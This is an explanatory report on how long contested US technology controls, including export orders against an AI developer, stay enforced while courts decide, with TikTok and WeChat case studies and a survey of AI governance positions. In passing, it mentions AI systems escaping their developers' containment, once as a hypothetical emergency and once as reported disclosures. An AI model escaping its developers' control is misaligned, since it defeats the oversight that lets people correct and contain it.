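# How long contested US technology controls stay in force, and whether that is long enough for fast-moving AI risks

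## How a government order stays in force while courts decide

US presidents often restrict a technology by order, without asking Congress for a new law. Since 2019, presidents and their agencies have put the Chinese telecoms firm Huawei on an export blacklist, tried to ban the video app TikTok, limited sales of advanced chips to China, imposed tariffs under emergency powers and restricted the AI company Anthropic. Such orders rest on broadly worded statutes, some decades old, and companies hurt by the orders often sue, arguing that the government had no power to act.

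A lawsuit of that kind can take more than a year, and the order may or may not be in force in the meantime. The *enforcement window* is the time from when a contested government measure becomes binding until a court, the government or a settlement ends it. It is separate from *legal durability*, which is how likely the measure is to survive a court challenge. President Trump signed an order restricting birthright citizenship on 20 January 2025. A federal judge in Seattle blocked it three days later, according to *Nationwide Injunctions in the First Hundred Days of the Second Trump Administration* (2025), a list by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's research staff. The Supreme Court did not hold the order unconstitutional until 30 June 2026, but lower courts kept it blocked for nearly all of the 17 months in between. The Supreme Court also struck down the emergency tariffs of 2025,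 but importers had to keep paying them until the ruling.

### One order, step by step

Suppose the president signs an order barring American companies from letting customers in one foreign country use a certain kind of software. One company sues and the others wait. The days in this timetable are invented, but the gaps between them are close to those in real cases from 2025 and 2026.

| Day | Event | Binds the company that sued? | Binds other companies? |
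|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | President signs the order | No | No |
| 30 | Order takes effect | Yes | Yes |
| 35 | One company sues | Yes | Yes |
| 42 | Judge grants a temporary restraining order | No | Yes |
| 56 | Judge grants a preliminary injunction | No | Yes |
| 75 | Higher court stays the injunction | Yes | Yes |
| 270 | Appeals court upholds the injunction; the stay continues | Yes | Yes |
| 520 | Supreme Court holds the order unlawful | No | No |

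The company that sued spends 457 days under the order. Without the stay on day 75, it would have spent 12 days under it and still won.

An order binds from its effective date, which can be the day it is signed or weeks later. Some orders bind only once an agency has written rules to carry them out. Filing a lawsuit does not by itself suspend an order, so a company that sues must still obey or risk penalties. It must also show that the order injures it, a requirement called standing.

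The fastest relief is a temporary restraining order, which Executive Functions' *Supreme Court Emergency Orders and Trump 2.0* calls an "emergency brake". A judge usually decides on the first papers, without a hearing. If the government has had no notice, the order lasts at most 14 days, and the judge can extend it for up to the same period again. Some judges act even sooner by issuing an administrative stay, which gives them time to consider the request. After the White House budget office told agencies in January 2025 to pause grants and other financial assistance, a judge in Washington entered an administrative stay on 28 January, a restraining order on 3 February and a preliminary injunction on 25 February.

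A preliminary injunction blocks a measure for as long as the case runs, and it usually follows a hearing and some evidence. The Supreme Court set the test in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (2008). A plaintiff must show that it is likely to win the case, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction, that the balance of hardships favours it, and that an injunction is in the public interest. Irreparable harm means harm that money cannot put right later, such as the permanent loss of customers. Some judges used to let a very strong showing on one part make up for a weak showing on another, but it is unsettled whether they still may.

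The government can then appeal. Because appeals take time, a court can grant a stay pending appeal, which suspends the lower court's ruling in the meantime. If that ruling was an injunction against the government, a stay puts the challenged measure back in force. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Nken v. Holder* (2009), a judge weighs whether the applicant has made a strong showing that it is likely to succeed, whether it will suffer irreparable injury without a stay, whether a stay will substantially injure the other parties, and where the public interest lies. This test resembles the one in *Winter*, but the government is now the applicant and must show its own irreparable injury.

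Irreparable injury has become easier for the government to prove. In recent decisions, the justices have tended to treat any injunction against a government policy as an irreparable injury to the government. If every injunction causes that injury, whether a court grants a stay depends mostly on who is likely to win. Yaradi (2026), in *The Regrettable Rebirth of Irreparable Harm to the Government*, counted 25 Supreme Court rulings in 2025 on emergency applications about the Trump administration's actions, of which the administration lost five. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a law blog, illustrated the incentive this creates with an imaginary White House conversation in which a legal adviser tells the president that courts will block a plainly unlawful order within days, then points out how generous the Supreme Court has been with stays.

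The Supreme Court also moves quickly at this stage. *Interim Orders, the Presidency, and Judicial Supremacy* (Goldsmith, 2025) lists how many days the Court took on each of 18 Trump-related applications from its 2024–25 term. The times range from 1 to 106 days, and the median is 18 days.

A plaintiff who loses before the trial judge can ask an appeals court to issue an injunction. Pleters (2026), in *The Courts of Appeals' Unlawful Injunctions*, argues that appeals courts lack clear statutory authority to do this. These injunctions have not been a major obstacle to the second Trump administration. The Congressional Research Service's *Nationwide Injunctions and Universal Judicial Relief One Year After Trump v. CASA* (2026) found no nationwide injunction of this type up to 27 June 2026.

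The appeals court decides months later whether the injunction was right, and the order can go in and out of force in the meantime. In February 2025 a judge in Maryland blocked parts of two executive orders against diversity programmes. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for that region, stayed the injunction on 14 March 2025 and vacated it in 2026, finding that the plaintiffs were unlikely to win. In such a case the order is back in force when the stay takes effect, and the blocked days do not count as days of enforcement.

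Courts apply these tests more favourably to the government when national security is at stake. In *Winter* the justices gave great weight to naval officers' judgement about the training they needed, and the Navy won on the balance of hardships and the public interest. Judges say they defer because the Constitution leaves foreign affairs and defence largely to the other branches, and because the executive has intelligence and expertise that courts lack. This deference also affects the likelihood of success, since judges are slower to reject the government's reading of a statute that concerns security.

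### Relief for people who did not sue

Until 27 June 2025, a single trial judge could block an order for the whole country. That day, in *Trump v. CASA, Inc.*, the Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that the Judiciary Act of 1789 does not authorise an injunction broader than the plaintiffs need for "complete relief". The order in the timetable therefore still binds companies that did not sue.

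The justices left open other routes to broad relief. One is vacatur, a court's cancellation of an agency's action for everyone, which judges grant under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the general law on agency decisions and their review by courts. The APA does not cover the president's own acts, so a court can vacate an agency's rule but not an executive order. Another route is a class action, in which a few plaintiffs sue for everybody in the same position. An injunction for a nationwide class blocks the policy completely. On 10 July 2025, 13 days after *CASA*, a judge in New Hampshire provisionally certified a class of all infants affected by the birthright order. States can also argue that only a nationwide block would give them complete relief, and the Ninth Circuit accepted this argument for the states that had sued over birthright citizenship.

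The Congressional Research Service found that, a year after *CASA*, 14 of the 34 nationwide injunctions that predated it were still in force nationwide and two more had become classwide injunctions. Appeals courts or the parties had undone five, only one of them even partly because of *CASA*. The larger change was in new cases. Judges issued 16 nationwide injunctions in the year after the ruling, compared with 34 in the five months before it, though the president also signed fewer executive orders, 104 compared with 164.

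*CASA* can also keep an order in force longer by reducing the government's incentive to appeal. A government facing a nationwide block has a strong reason to appeal, but one that has lost only to a few plaintiffs can accept those losses and keep enforcing the order against everyone else, so the question may never reach the Supreme Court. The ruling matters much less for an order aimed at a single company, because an injunction protecting that company blocks the whole order.

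### The legal tools, and how each slows a challenge

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) lets the president restrict foreign transactions in a declared emergency. An IEEPA order can take effect at once, without a public comment period. Because the APA does not cover the order, a challenger has to argue that the president went beyond the statute or violated the Constitution. Agency rules that carry out the order are more vulnerable in court, because the APA covers them and a judge can vacate them.

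Export controls are harder to challenge under the APA. These controls, run mainly by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), require a licence to send listed technology to foreign countries or persons. Their main basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which exempts almost everything officials do under it from the APA's sections on rulemaking and judicial review (50 U.S.C. § 4821). BIS therefore need not publish a draft and wait for comments. A company that thinks a control is arbitrary or badly explained cannot sue on those grounds or ask for vacatur under the APA, which closes one of the routes that *CASA* left open.

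Apart from constitutional claims, the remaining option is a suit arguing that officials acted *ultra vires*, beyond their legal powers. The D.C. Circuit's *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022) shows how hard such a suit is to win. Changji runs a spinning mill in Xinjiang, and Commerce blacklisted it in July 2020 over forced labour. The company argued, respectably on an ordinary reading, that the relevant section of the act covers weapons, terrorism and critical infrastructure but does not mention human rights. A plaintiff in such a suit must show that Congress barred review only by implication, that no other procedure for review exists, and that the agency plainly exceeded its powers and broke a prohibition that is "clear and mandatory". The judges also gave the government extra deference because the statute concerns foreign policy and national security. They called the claim a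 "Hail Mary pass", a phrase from an earlier case, and refused the injunction on 19 July 2022, when the mill had been on the list for two years.

The blacklist in that case was the Entity List, the BIS list of foreign organisations to which nobody may send US technology without a licence. A committee of several agencies decides who goes on it, and by regulation must have "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the organisation threatens US security or foreign policy. The D.C. Circuit doubted that a court could enforce even that standard in an *ultra vires* suit, and declined to examine the facts against Changji. A listed firm can petition the committee for removal. Moloney (2025), a law student writing for the *Administrative Law Review*, criticises the process for its delays and for how little the government explains to listed firms.

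An "is informed" letter is quicker than a listing. BIS writes to one company to say that certain exports now need a licence, and the requirement takes effect immediately, without public rulemaking. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) describes the letters as private and fairly routine for chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China, where they often come before a broader public rule. S&P Global (2026) reported that the June 2026 letter to Anthropic did not go through review by other agencies, and the head of BIS told Congress that it did not have to. Secrecy also slows legal challenges, because customers and competitors may not know that a letter exists. The recipient may need BIS's goodwill for its next licence, which gives it a reason to negotiate before suing.

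### How often and how fast courts block executive actions

No study measures the median time a challenged measure stays in force. The public trackers record each case's status but not how many days the measure was in force. A median would also be hard to calculate because many cases are still running, and counting only the finished ones would make it too short.

Litigation trackers show that challengers often win early. Adam Feldman's *Rule By Lawsuit* (Above the Law, 2025) analysed 327 district court cases against executive orders up to the first half of August 2025. In 232 of the 274 cases with a clear outcome, or about 85%, a judge had blocked the order or a related agency action at least in part. Judges issued blocks against more than half of the major orders, often within weeks. The Congressional Research Service found 25 nationwide injunctions between 20 January and 29 April 2025. Because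 the policies were also new, each injunction came within a hundred days of the policy it blocked.

Just Security's *Litigation Tracker*, a running list of suits against the administration, had reached 949 cases by 28 August 2026. It listed 293 wins for the plaintiffs, 160 wins for the government and 411 pending cases. Plaintiffs therefore led in 65% of the cases where one side was ahead, a lower share than Feldman's. Their total includes 138 temporary blocks, which a higher court could still lift. Democracy Forward (2026), a group that litigates against the administration, put the government's loss rate at 70 to 80% and noted that fewer than 5% of cases had reached the Supreme Court. The government's 80% success rate there in 2025 therefore comes from a small set of disputes, most of which it chose itself.

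These rates are a poor guide to technology controls. Plaintiffs pick their courts, and 104 of Feldman's 327 cases were in the District of Columbia. The cases also concern different subjects. Of the 34 nationwide injunctions before *CASA*, ten concerned federal funding and six the running or closure of federal agencies. Only one, in the tariff litigation, was against a measure under IEEPA, and none was against an export control. For a control under the 2018 act, which is not subject to APA review, an early block is probably much less likely than any of the rates in these tables.

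### Three ways a window closes

A court ruling is the most visible way for a government order to end. When the Energy Department changed its grant policy for universities, a judge in Massachusetts issued a restraining order on 16 April 2025, a preliminary injunction on 15 May and a final judgment vacating the change on 30 June. Eleven weeks from restraining order to final judgment is fast, and the department had no chance to revive the policy in between.

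The government can also reverse itself. In spring 2025, immigration officials cancelled the registrations of many foreign students. More than 100 lawsuits and 50 restraining orders followed, and the government restored the records on or about 25 April, before any higher court had decided whether the cancellations were lawful. Such a reversal leaves officials free to try again, perhaps with better documentation.

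Challengers sometimes settle, dropping their suit in return for terms. The American Library Association had sued over the dismantling of the federal agency that funds museums and libraries. On 9 April 2026 a judge denied the association a preliminary injunction, and the parties settled the same day, with the government agreeing to stop the dismantling. This was a smaller concession than it appears, because a permanent injunction in a separate Rhode Island case already protected the agency. Among the 34 cases that the Congressional Research Service followed, the Supreme Court struck down one policy and district judges vacated two. In four of the cases, the government agreed to drop the policy and the plaintiffs dismissed their suits.

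## Three views on imposing a control that courts may strike down

A contested order can be in force for months before a court rules on it, or end in a deal before any ruling. Writers on AI policy draw different lessons from this. Some think the time gained is worth having even if the order is later struck down. Others think officials should impose only controls that will survive in court. A third view is that court timetables matter little, because companies comply and bargain long before a judgment. Few of these writers directly ask whether a president should act on weak authority. They wrote about pauses, licensing or executive power, so their answers to that question are partly inferred.

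### Buying time

The case for buying time starts from the belief that the danger is close and the harm would be irreversible. Barnett and Scher (2025) wrote *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* for the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risk of human extinction from AI. They think the current course of AI development will probably end in catastrophe, and they want governments to build the means to halt work on the most capable systems worldwide, for decades if necessary. Governments would first deal with any emergency, such as an AI system that had escaped its developer's control, then impose a pause lasting months to years, and then a long-term moratorium under international agreement.

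The pause covers the time needed to set up a moratorium, which requires treaties, inspectors and ways to monitor the specialised chips on which developers train AI. Barnett and Scher suggest that the US might pause alone at first and use its lead over China to negotiate. A pause at home would also send "a clear and costly signal" that the US took the risk seriously, which could make an agreement more likely. If the US lead is small, they say, the pause has to include China from the start.

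They leave the legal question open. Their roughly 400 research questions include whether the president could halt AI development tomorrow and which legal powers would be relevant, and they describe institutional questions as outside their expertise. Any defense of a legally weak order based on their agenda is therefore a reconstruction, though it requires only a few added steps. An order can take effect at once, while a statute or treaty takes much longer. If a court strikes the order down after nine months, developers will still have lost nine months, which officials could have used to draft a bill, test the systems in question or open talks. If the harm is extinction, even a modest chance of preventing it outweighs a probable defeat in court.

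Parts of the agenda count against this reading. Barnett and Scher have in mind a pause of months to years, so an order struck down within weeks would be too short. They also worry about anything that would make a long moratorium harder to reach later, including public disapproval. A prominent court defeat could produce that disapproval.

Other writers have looked for powers that a president could use without Congress. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 memo from the legal research organisation Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), concedes that a robust system for licensing and tracking frontier models (those among the most capable at a given time) would almost certainly need new legislation. Without it, existing statutes might provide some oversight, and the memo names the Defense Production Act, the export control regulations and IEEPA as particularly promising.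 The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president direct industry to supply what national defence needs. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, and the group Governing for Impact also listed that act and IEEPA in 2024, in work meant to start a discussion.

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), from the same institute as the memo, is not part of this camp, although it aims to keep strong options open to governments. It argues that governments should avoid heavy rules on AI for now and spend almost without limit on being ready to regulate later. It proposes that they protect whistleblowers, test models, hire experts, require developers to report on their models, and write flexible rules, some of which would take effect only when a set condition occurs. It does support one premise of the buy-time case, arguing that building such capacity takes years and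 that if governments wait until the risks are unmistakable, "the decisive window for proportionate action will likely have closed".

Winter and Bullock, though, lean against relying on weak authority. They want lawful powers in place before anyone needs them. They deliberately left an expansion of emergency powers such as the Defense Production Act out of their proposals, because a government could use those powers to entrench itself or punish its opponents. They cite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in which the government appeared to be using powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime against an American company over a contract negotiation. They admit that in a real emergency one might want the executive to take the same actions quickly, such as forcing a company to change a dangerous model. Bullock (2026) restated the strategy in July, weeks after the export order against Anthropic,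 and still advised against over-regulating in the short term. In August, after several AI companies had disclosed that their systems had escaped containment, Mackenzie Arnold, who directs the institute's US policy work, called for "well-defined government response capabilities" before the next major incident, according to LawAI (2026).

None of these writers explicitly defends issuing a legally weak order. The MIRI agenda argues for urgency and the 2024 memo lists tools, but a reader has to combine them to reach the claim that an order is worth issuing even if it will probably lose in court.

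### Building controls that survive

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), co-written by one of the two MIRI authors, makes the main case against relying on weak authority. Mark and Scher share the fear of advanced AI and much of the impatience. They recall that the US created its aviation regulator in response to a mid-air collision over the Grand Canyon in 1956, and argue that waiting for a disaster may be fatal with AI. Yet they tell policymakers to choose rules that courts will uphold and that are unlikely to be litigated. They value legal durability because it keeps a control enforceable for longer, and in their account careful drafting determines whether courts vacate a control or leave it in place "long enough to constrain AI risks".

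Mark and Scher test two policies. Approval regulation would make developers prove that a model is safe before they train or release it, much as drug companies must before they sell a medicine. Research classification would keep dangerous AI findings secret, as the Atomic Energy Act does for nuclear weapons. They conclude that no agency can do either under existing law. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), judges also no longer defer to an agency's own reading of its statute.

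Mark and Scher think the Defense Production Act does not fill the gap. Congress wrote it to secure supplies, and a licensing scheme would restrict them. The act lets the president put government orders ahead of private contracts, stop people from hoarding scarce materials and demand information from companies. A generous reading might let officials make cloud companies turn away customers whom the government had not vetted, but it would not let them block a model's release. Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are also hardly scarce, since anyone who has them can copy them. Mark and Scher call the litigation risk "too high" for a president to depend on the act.

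They also concede that nobody challenged President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI in court before President Trump rescinded it, which is the best evidence for the other side. Critics had said the order's use of the Defense Production Act was improper. But this is weak evidence that a stricter order would also go unchallenged. Winter and Bullock estimate that the reporting rule BIS proposed under the order would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. Companies had little reason to sue over that, whereas a ban on releasing a model could cost one of them billions.

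Courts could also strike down a control on free speech grounds. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that researchers write and discuss, but probably not model weights. If so, classifying AI research would be a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it happens, which courts allow only if publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. An approval scheme would have a better chance in court if it set clear standards, required prompt decisions, allowed judicial review and made the government justify each refusal. An unexplained letter to one company would meet few of these conditions, if a court applied them.

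A control on knowledge or software can also survive in court and still fail because what it controls has spread, as one of their own cases illustrates. In 1979 a federal judge barred *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published the information.

The larger difficulty is speed. White House reviewers can take up to 90 days over a significant draft rule, the public then has 30 to 60 days to comment, and a second review can take another 90 days. These steps can take seven or eight months, not counting the time to write the rule and answer the comments. An agency that wants to ask ten or more companies the same questions may also have to wait up to 208 days for approval, and may have to repeat the process when its safety tests change. Mark and Scher call this unacceptable for a technology that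 moves so fast. They want Congress to exempt an AI regulator from most of these steps, so their whole programme depends on Congress. They accept that existing emergency powers may be enough in a true emergency.

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor at the University of Minnesota, proposed a similar remedy but reasoned differently. He wrote three days after a Commerce Department letter had led Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models. He found the letter's legal basis plausible, but his doubts depended on what exactly it controlled. Model weights fit the export rules best, but they stay on Anthropic's servers when customers use a model, so a control on weights would not affect ordinary users. The rules might also cover dangerous information that a model produces. It is much less clear that they cover remote use of a model, because officials have not traditionally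 treated foreigners' use of software on American servers as an export. The House passed a bill in January 2026 that would treat such use as an export.

Rozenshtein objects that the letter had no standards behind it. If Washington means to switch frontier models on and off, he argues, Congress must write "meaningful standards and a defined process". Days before the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made a similar proposal, that the government have power to block dangerous models along with protection against political favouritism. Neither bases his argument on the chance that courts would strike down a control.

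The claim that it is not worth imposing a control that courts will probably strike down therefore goes further than these texts do. Its supporters could make two other arguments. A company that expects to win in court soon has less reason to change its plans, so a legally weak order may achieve little even while it is in force. A defeat can also set a precedent that narrows the statute for later presidents, who may need it more.

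### Bargaining under threat

Both positions assume that the order and the lawsuit decide the outcome. In Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026), Heath describes a style of government in which they often do not. A chokepoint is a point in a network, such as a supply of chips or a source of funds, that others cannot do without. Whoever controls it can reward allies, punish opponents and set rules, and Heath argues that the second Trump administration has arranged much of its power around chokepoints.

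His main example is the executive order on AI of 2 June 2026, which cites no statute and requires no licence. Under the order, the National Security Agency is to assess the hacking abilities of new models through a classified process. Developers of models that the agency designates would then voluntarily give the government 30 days' access before releasing the models to "trusted partners", which the order does not define. The administration first planned on 90 days, and shortening the period helped win companies' support.

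Heath argues that companies join these partnerships because they benefit. A leading developer that becomes a trusted partner gets government protection for its position, while smaller rivals struggle to catch up. Large firms that are sure of their access may do better by influencing how officials use their discretion than they would under a comprehensive statute. The resulting rules can also last, even though no court has reviewed them and Congress has not voted on them. In this account, a judge's view of the government's powers matters less than what each side can offer the other.

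Heath criticises this arrangement, which he likens to patronage, but writes that a compulsory permit system without a plausible statute behind it would be "immediately frustrated by the courts". The bargaining thesis works best where the government has some legal footing, or where it asks for cooperation and can grant or withhold other favours.

The law firm HSF Kramer (2026), which advises businesses, calls the June framework voluntary on its face but "backed by the threat of immediate imposition of export controls". Anthropic chose to work with the government on the June export order instead of suing, and Commerce withdrew the order within three weeks. The firm advises other businesses to consider whether negotiation may bring "faster and more favorable outcomes than litigation". It also cites press reports that the administration asked OpenAI, without a formal order, to release its GPT-5.6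 model first to a small group of approved organisations.

This is advice to clients about their own interests, and it rests mainly on one case. Other facts in the same account complicate the advice. Anthropic had shown the government its model before release, and the government still issued the export order. In the same year, Anthropic sued over the Pentagon's supply-chain designation but negotiated over the export order. Rozenshtein thought the designation was legally dubious and the export order plausible, which suggests that the choice between suing and negotiating depends partly on how likely a measure is to survive in court. Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian staff lost access to the models, did sue over the export order. A customer takes no part in the negotiations and has less to lose by going to court.

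### Where the views part

A rough sum brings the disagreements together:

*Net value = s × (W − g) × (1 − c) × v + L − q × D*

The first part is the delay an order causes, multiplied by the value of each month of delay. Suppose an order stands for eight months (*W*), begins to constrain developers after two (*g*), and slows their work by half from then on (*s*). It causes three months of delay. If developers later make up a third of that by working faster (*c*), two months remain, each with a value of *v*. *L* is the value of any other change that outlasts the order, such as a new safety practice or a negotiated promise. *q* is the chance of a court defeat, and *D* is the harm it would do. These figures are invented, but each term can be examined in the real cases.

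1. How long do windows last? The buy-time argument needs a fairly long *W* even for orders on doubtful authority. Mark and Scher's advice has most force if weak orders fall quickly, and loses some of it if such orders regularly survive for a year or more.

2. Do the effects remain after the control ends? A *lasting effect* is any change caused by a control that remains afterwards, and it can be good or bad. *Catch-up* is the share of a delay that developers recover once they are free again. If catch-up is nearly complete, an order has to achieve something else during its window. A bargain can have a large *L* even when the government only threatens an order, so *W* is zero.

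3. Does the control bite in time? Companies can stockpile chips before a rule starts, and a customer may not feel the shortage until the stock runs out. An order can therefore run for most of its window before it constrains anybody.

4. What can a short order on an AI model do? Withdrawing a model from customers protects them from misuse of that model, at least while other companies offer nothing similar. It need not slow the developer's research at all, in which case *s* is close to zero and the order buys none of the time that Barnett and Scher want.

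5. What is a month worth? If AI systems improve a great deal in a few months, a short delay covers a larger step in capability. It is valuable only if someone uses it, for example to repair vulnerable software or pass a law, and if foreign developers do not take the lead meanwhile.

6. What does a defeat cost? The bill may include refunds, lost trust and a narrower statute, and the Supreme Court's 2021 ruling against a federal eviction moratorium is one precedent for the last of these. For someone who expects extinction, almost any such bill is small beside a real chance of preventing it. For someone who expects several smaller emergencies over the coming years, losing the statute in the first one could be the most expensive part of the order.

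## Does a weak legal basis mean a short life? TikTok, WeChat, Xiaomi and encryption software

Courts can block a legally weak order before it takes effect, as they did with President Trump's bans on TikTok and WeChat in 2020 and a ban on investing in the phone maker Xiaomi in 2021. But legal strength does not always determine how long a control is enforced. A TikTok law that the Supreme Court upheld went unenforced for a year, while export rules on encryption software stayed in force for three years after a court ruled them unconstitutional.

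### Two app bans that never took effect

On 6 August 2020 Trump signed two orders under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). One was against TikTok, the video app owned by ByteDance of Beijing, and the other was against WeChat, a messaging, social media and payment app made by the Chinese firm Tencent. He said he was concerned that the Chinese Communist Party could use the apps to collect Americans' data, censor posts and spread disinformation. Each order gave the Commerce Department 45 days to list the business dealings that would become illegal.

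Commerce issued both lists on 18 September. The WeChat list barred app stores from offering the app from 20 September, and barred American firms from hosting it, speeding up its traffic or processing its payments. TikTok would leave the app stores at 11.59 p.m. on 27 September and lose its hosting on 12 November. People could legally keep using the apps they had, but the apps would stop working properly. The commerce secretary said that WeChat would be shut down in the US "for all practical purposes", and the judge in the WeChat case later quoted the remark against the government.

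WeChat's users, rather than its owner Tencent, sued to stop the ban. On 19 September, a day before it was due to start, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California granted them a preliminary injunction on free speech grounds (*U.S. WeChat Users Alliance v. Trump*, 2020). WeChat had about 19 million regular users in the US. Many of them had no adequate substitute, because China blocks Facebook and WhatsApp and because they read little English. One plaintiff ran a mental health charity that used WeChat to reach more than 400 clients, most of whom were elderly, had limited English or both. The judge accepted that China posed a serious threat in general but called the evidence about WeChat itself "modest". She also noted narrower options, such as keeping the app off government phones.

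The WeChat users obtained an injunction without showing that they would probably win their case. Courts in that region still allow one when a plaintiff raises "serious questions" and the hardship tips sharply in its favour, and the judge relied on that rule. She was not persuaded that the ban went beyond IEEPA. The users might have lost in a court that requires plaintiffs to show they will probably win.

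TikTok's case rested on an exception in IEEPA, which does not let a president regulate, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of informational materials such as films, photographs and news feeds. Congress added this exception in 1988, after officials had seized books and magazines from embargoed countries, and widened it in 1994 to cover any format or medium. The government argued that its list affected only dealings between businesses, not users. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (2020), Judge Carl Nichols, whom Trump had appointed, answered that the purpose and effect of the list was to reduce the number of American users to zero, which at least indirectly regulated their videos. He blocked the app-store ban on 27 September, hours before it was due to begin.

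A suit by three people who made their living on TikTok led to a block on the other prohibitions. They failed to get a temporary restraining order on 26 September, but on 30 October the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, in *Marland v. Trump* (2020), blocked the whole list under the same exception, 13 days before the hosting ban was due to take effect. Nichols extended his own block to the full list on 7 December.

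The government appealed, but no appeals court ruled on whether the bans were lawful. President Biden revoked both orders on 9 June 2021 through *Executive Order 14034* (2021), and Commerce rescinded its lists of prohibited transactions a week later. In its Federal Register notice, *Rescission of Identification of Prohibited Transactions With Respect to TikTok and WeChat* (2021), the department acknowledged that courts had blocked every prohibition before it took effect. The orders stood for 307 days, but the bans were never enforced.

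Weak authority alone does not explain the zero days in force. The 45-day delay gave the challengers time to reach a judge before anything bound them, even though Trump had written in the WeChat order that advance notice would make the measures ineffectual because people can move money instantly. Splitting the ban between a presidential order and a Commerce list also helped the challengers. The APA did not cover the president's own orders, but the Pennsylvania judge held that she could review Commerce's list under it.

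Judging by the court dates, a ban on TikTok or WeChat that took effect on signature would probably have lasted about one to six weeks, depending on how fast somebody sued. TikTok sued on 18 September and won its first injunction nine days later. The WeChat users, who sued before Commerce had listed the banned transactions, waited 29 days for theirs.

### What the pressure on TikTok still produced

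Trump signed another TikTok order, with a firmer legal basis, on 14 August 2020. It required ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business by 12 November. It relied on section 721 of the Defense Production Act, which lets a president undo foreign purchases of American companies after a review by CFIUS, a committee of several agencies. ByteDance had entered the US market partly by buying an app called Musical.ly. No court struck this order down, but CFIUS extended the deadline to 27 November and then to 4 December, and the government did not enforce the order when the last deadline passed. The order remained in effect, unenforced, for five years.

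Officials intended the app bans to work alongside the sale order. An internal Commerce memorandum, which the Washington court quoted, described a "phased" approach that would reduce some of the risk immediately and leave time for CFIUS to negotiate. The pressure quickly produced a tentative deal. Fortune (2020) reported that the Treasury, ByteDance and the software company Oracle had agreed terms on 16 September, two days before Commerce issued its lists. The deal would have left ByteDance with a majority stake, but the parties never completed it, and after the injunctions ByteDance had less reason to hurry.

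The talks with CFIUS continued, however, and TikTok reorganised in response. On 17 June 2022 it reportedly finished moving its American users' data to Oracle's servers (Sofield, Satira and Hinerfeld, 2022, *TikTok and Oracle Ink Data-Storage Agreement*). A month later it set up a subsidiary, TikTok U.S. Data Security, to handle that data and decisions about what users may post. According to Lawfare, a website on national security law, the wider plan, known as Project Texas, was for an independent board to run the subsidiary and report to CFIUS instead of ByteDance. CFIUS would review the board's members, and Oracle would check the data going in and out.

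This effect has lasted, but it probably came more from the sale order than from the blocked bans. The injunctions had removed the threat of a shutdown by late 2020, and most of the work came after that. By then, the only relief left for TikTok to win was an end to the sale order, which was up to CFIUS. The two pressures overlapped in autumn 2020, so nobody can fully separate their effects.

The government did not think the result was good enough. The two sides failed to reach a national security agreement, and Congress then passed the divestiture law of 2024. The plan was also expensive for what it settled. When the White House gave Oracle a similar security role in 2025, Bloomberg Government's *Oracle's Role in TikTok Security Panned as Rerun of Flawed Plan* (2025) reported that TikTok and Oracle had already spent several years and billions of dollars on the first version.

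### A law the Supreme Court upheld and the president did not enforce

The Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act had the strong legal basis that the 2020 bans lacked. Congress passed it by 352 votes to 65 in the House and 79 to 18 in the Senate, and the act named TikTok and ByteDance. From 19 January 2025 it prohibited app stores and hosting companies from serving TikTok unless ByteDance had sold the American business. Violators risked penalties of up to $5,000 for each user. TikTok argued that the act violated the First Amendment, but the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld it in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* on 17 January 2025, a week after hearing the case.

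The law's full effect lasted about half a day. President Biden, who was leaving office on 20 January, had said he would not enforce the deadline, but TikTok shut itself down in the US late on 18 January. It came back around midday on the 19th, after Trump promised an order protecting the companies that served it. Apple and Google kept the app out of their stores until 13 February, 25 days after the law took effect. By then the Justice Department had given them written assurances. Americans could not download TikTok during those 25 days because the two companies feared later penalties, although the government was no longer threatening any.

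On his first day in office, Trump ordered the attorney general not to enforce the law for 75 days. He extended the pause in April, June and September 2025. The White House's 25 September order, *Saving TikTok While Protecting National Security*, then paused enforcement for 120 days, until 23 January 2026. The new owners closed the deal on 22 January, 368 days after the law took effect.

The legal case for these orders was weak. The act allows a president one short delay if a sale is close to completion, but no sale was that close in January 2025, and Trump did not invoke the provision. Presidents have some discretion over whom to prosecute, but Just Security's *Trump’s Dictatorial Theory of Presidential Power* argues that Trump went much further by also telling the attorney general to inform companies in writing that they had not broken the law. The Justice Department later defended the pause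 by arguing that enforcement would interfere with the president's duties in national security and foreign affairs. Harvard law professor Jack Goldsmith called this "an astounding assertion of executive power".

Even so, no court stopped the pause. Few had standing to sue, because the companies the law regulated, including TikTok, Apple, Google and Oracle, were better off without enforcement, as were TikTok's 170 million users. Members of Congress who objected would have struggled to show that the delay harmed them personally. An order with a weak legal basis can therefore last as long as the president wants if it favours the companies it affects.

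Whether the final deal obeys the law is still disputed. The act requires an end to Chinese control and to any "operational relationship" with ByteDance, including cooperation on the algorithm that recommends videos. According to Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes*, Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investor, together hold 45% of the new joint venture. Affiliates of existing ByteDance investors hold nearly a third, and ByteDance keeps just under 20%. The venture will license the algorithm from ByteDance and retrain it on American users' data.

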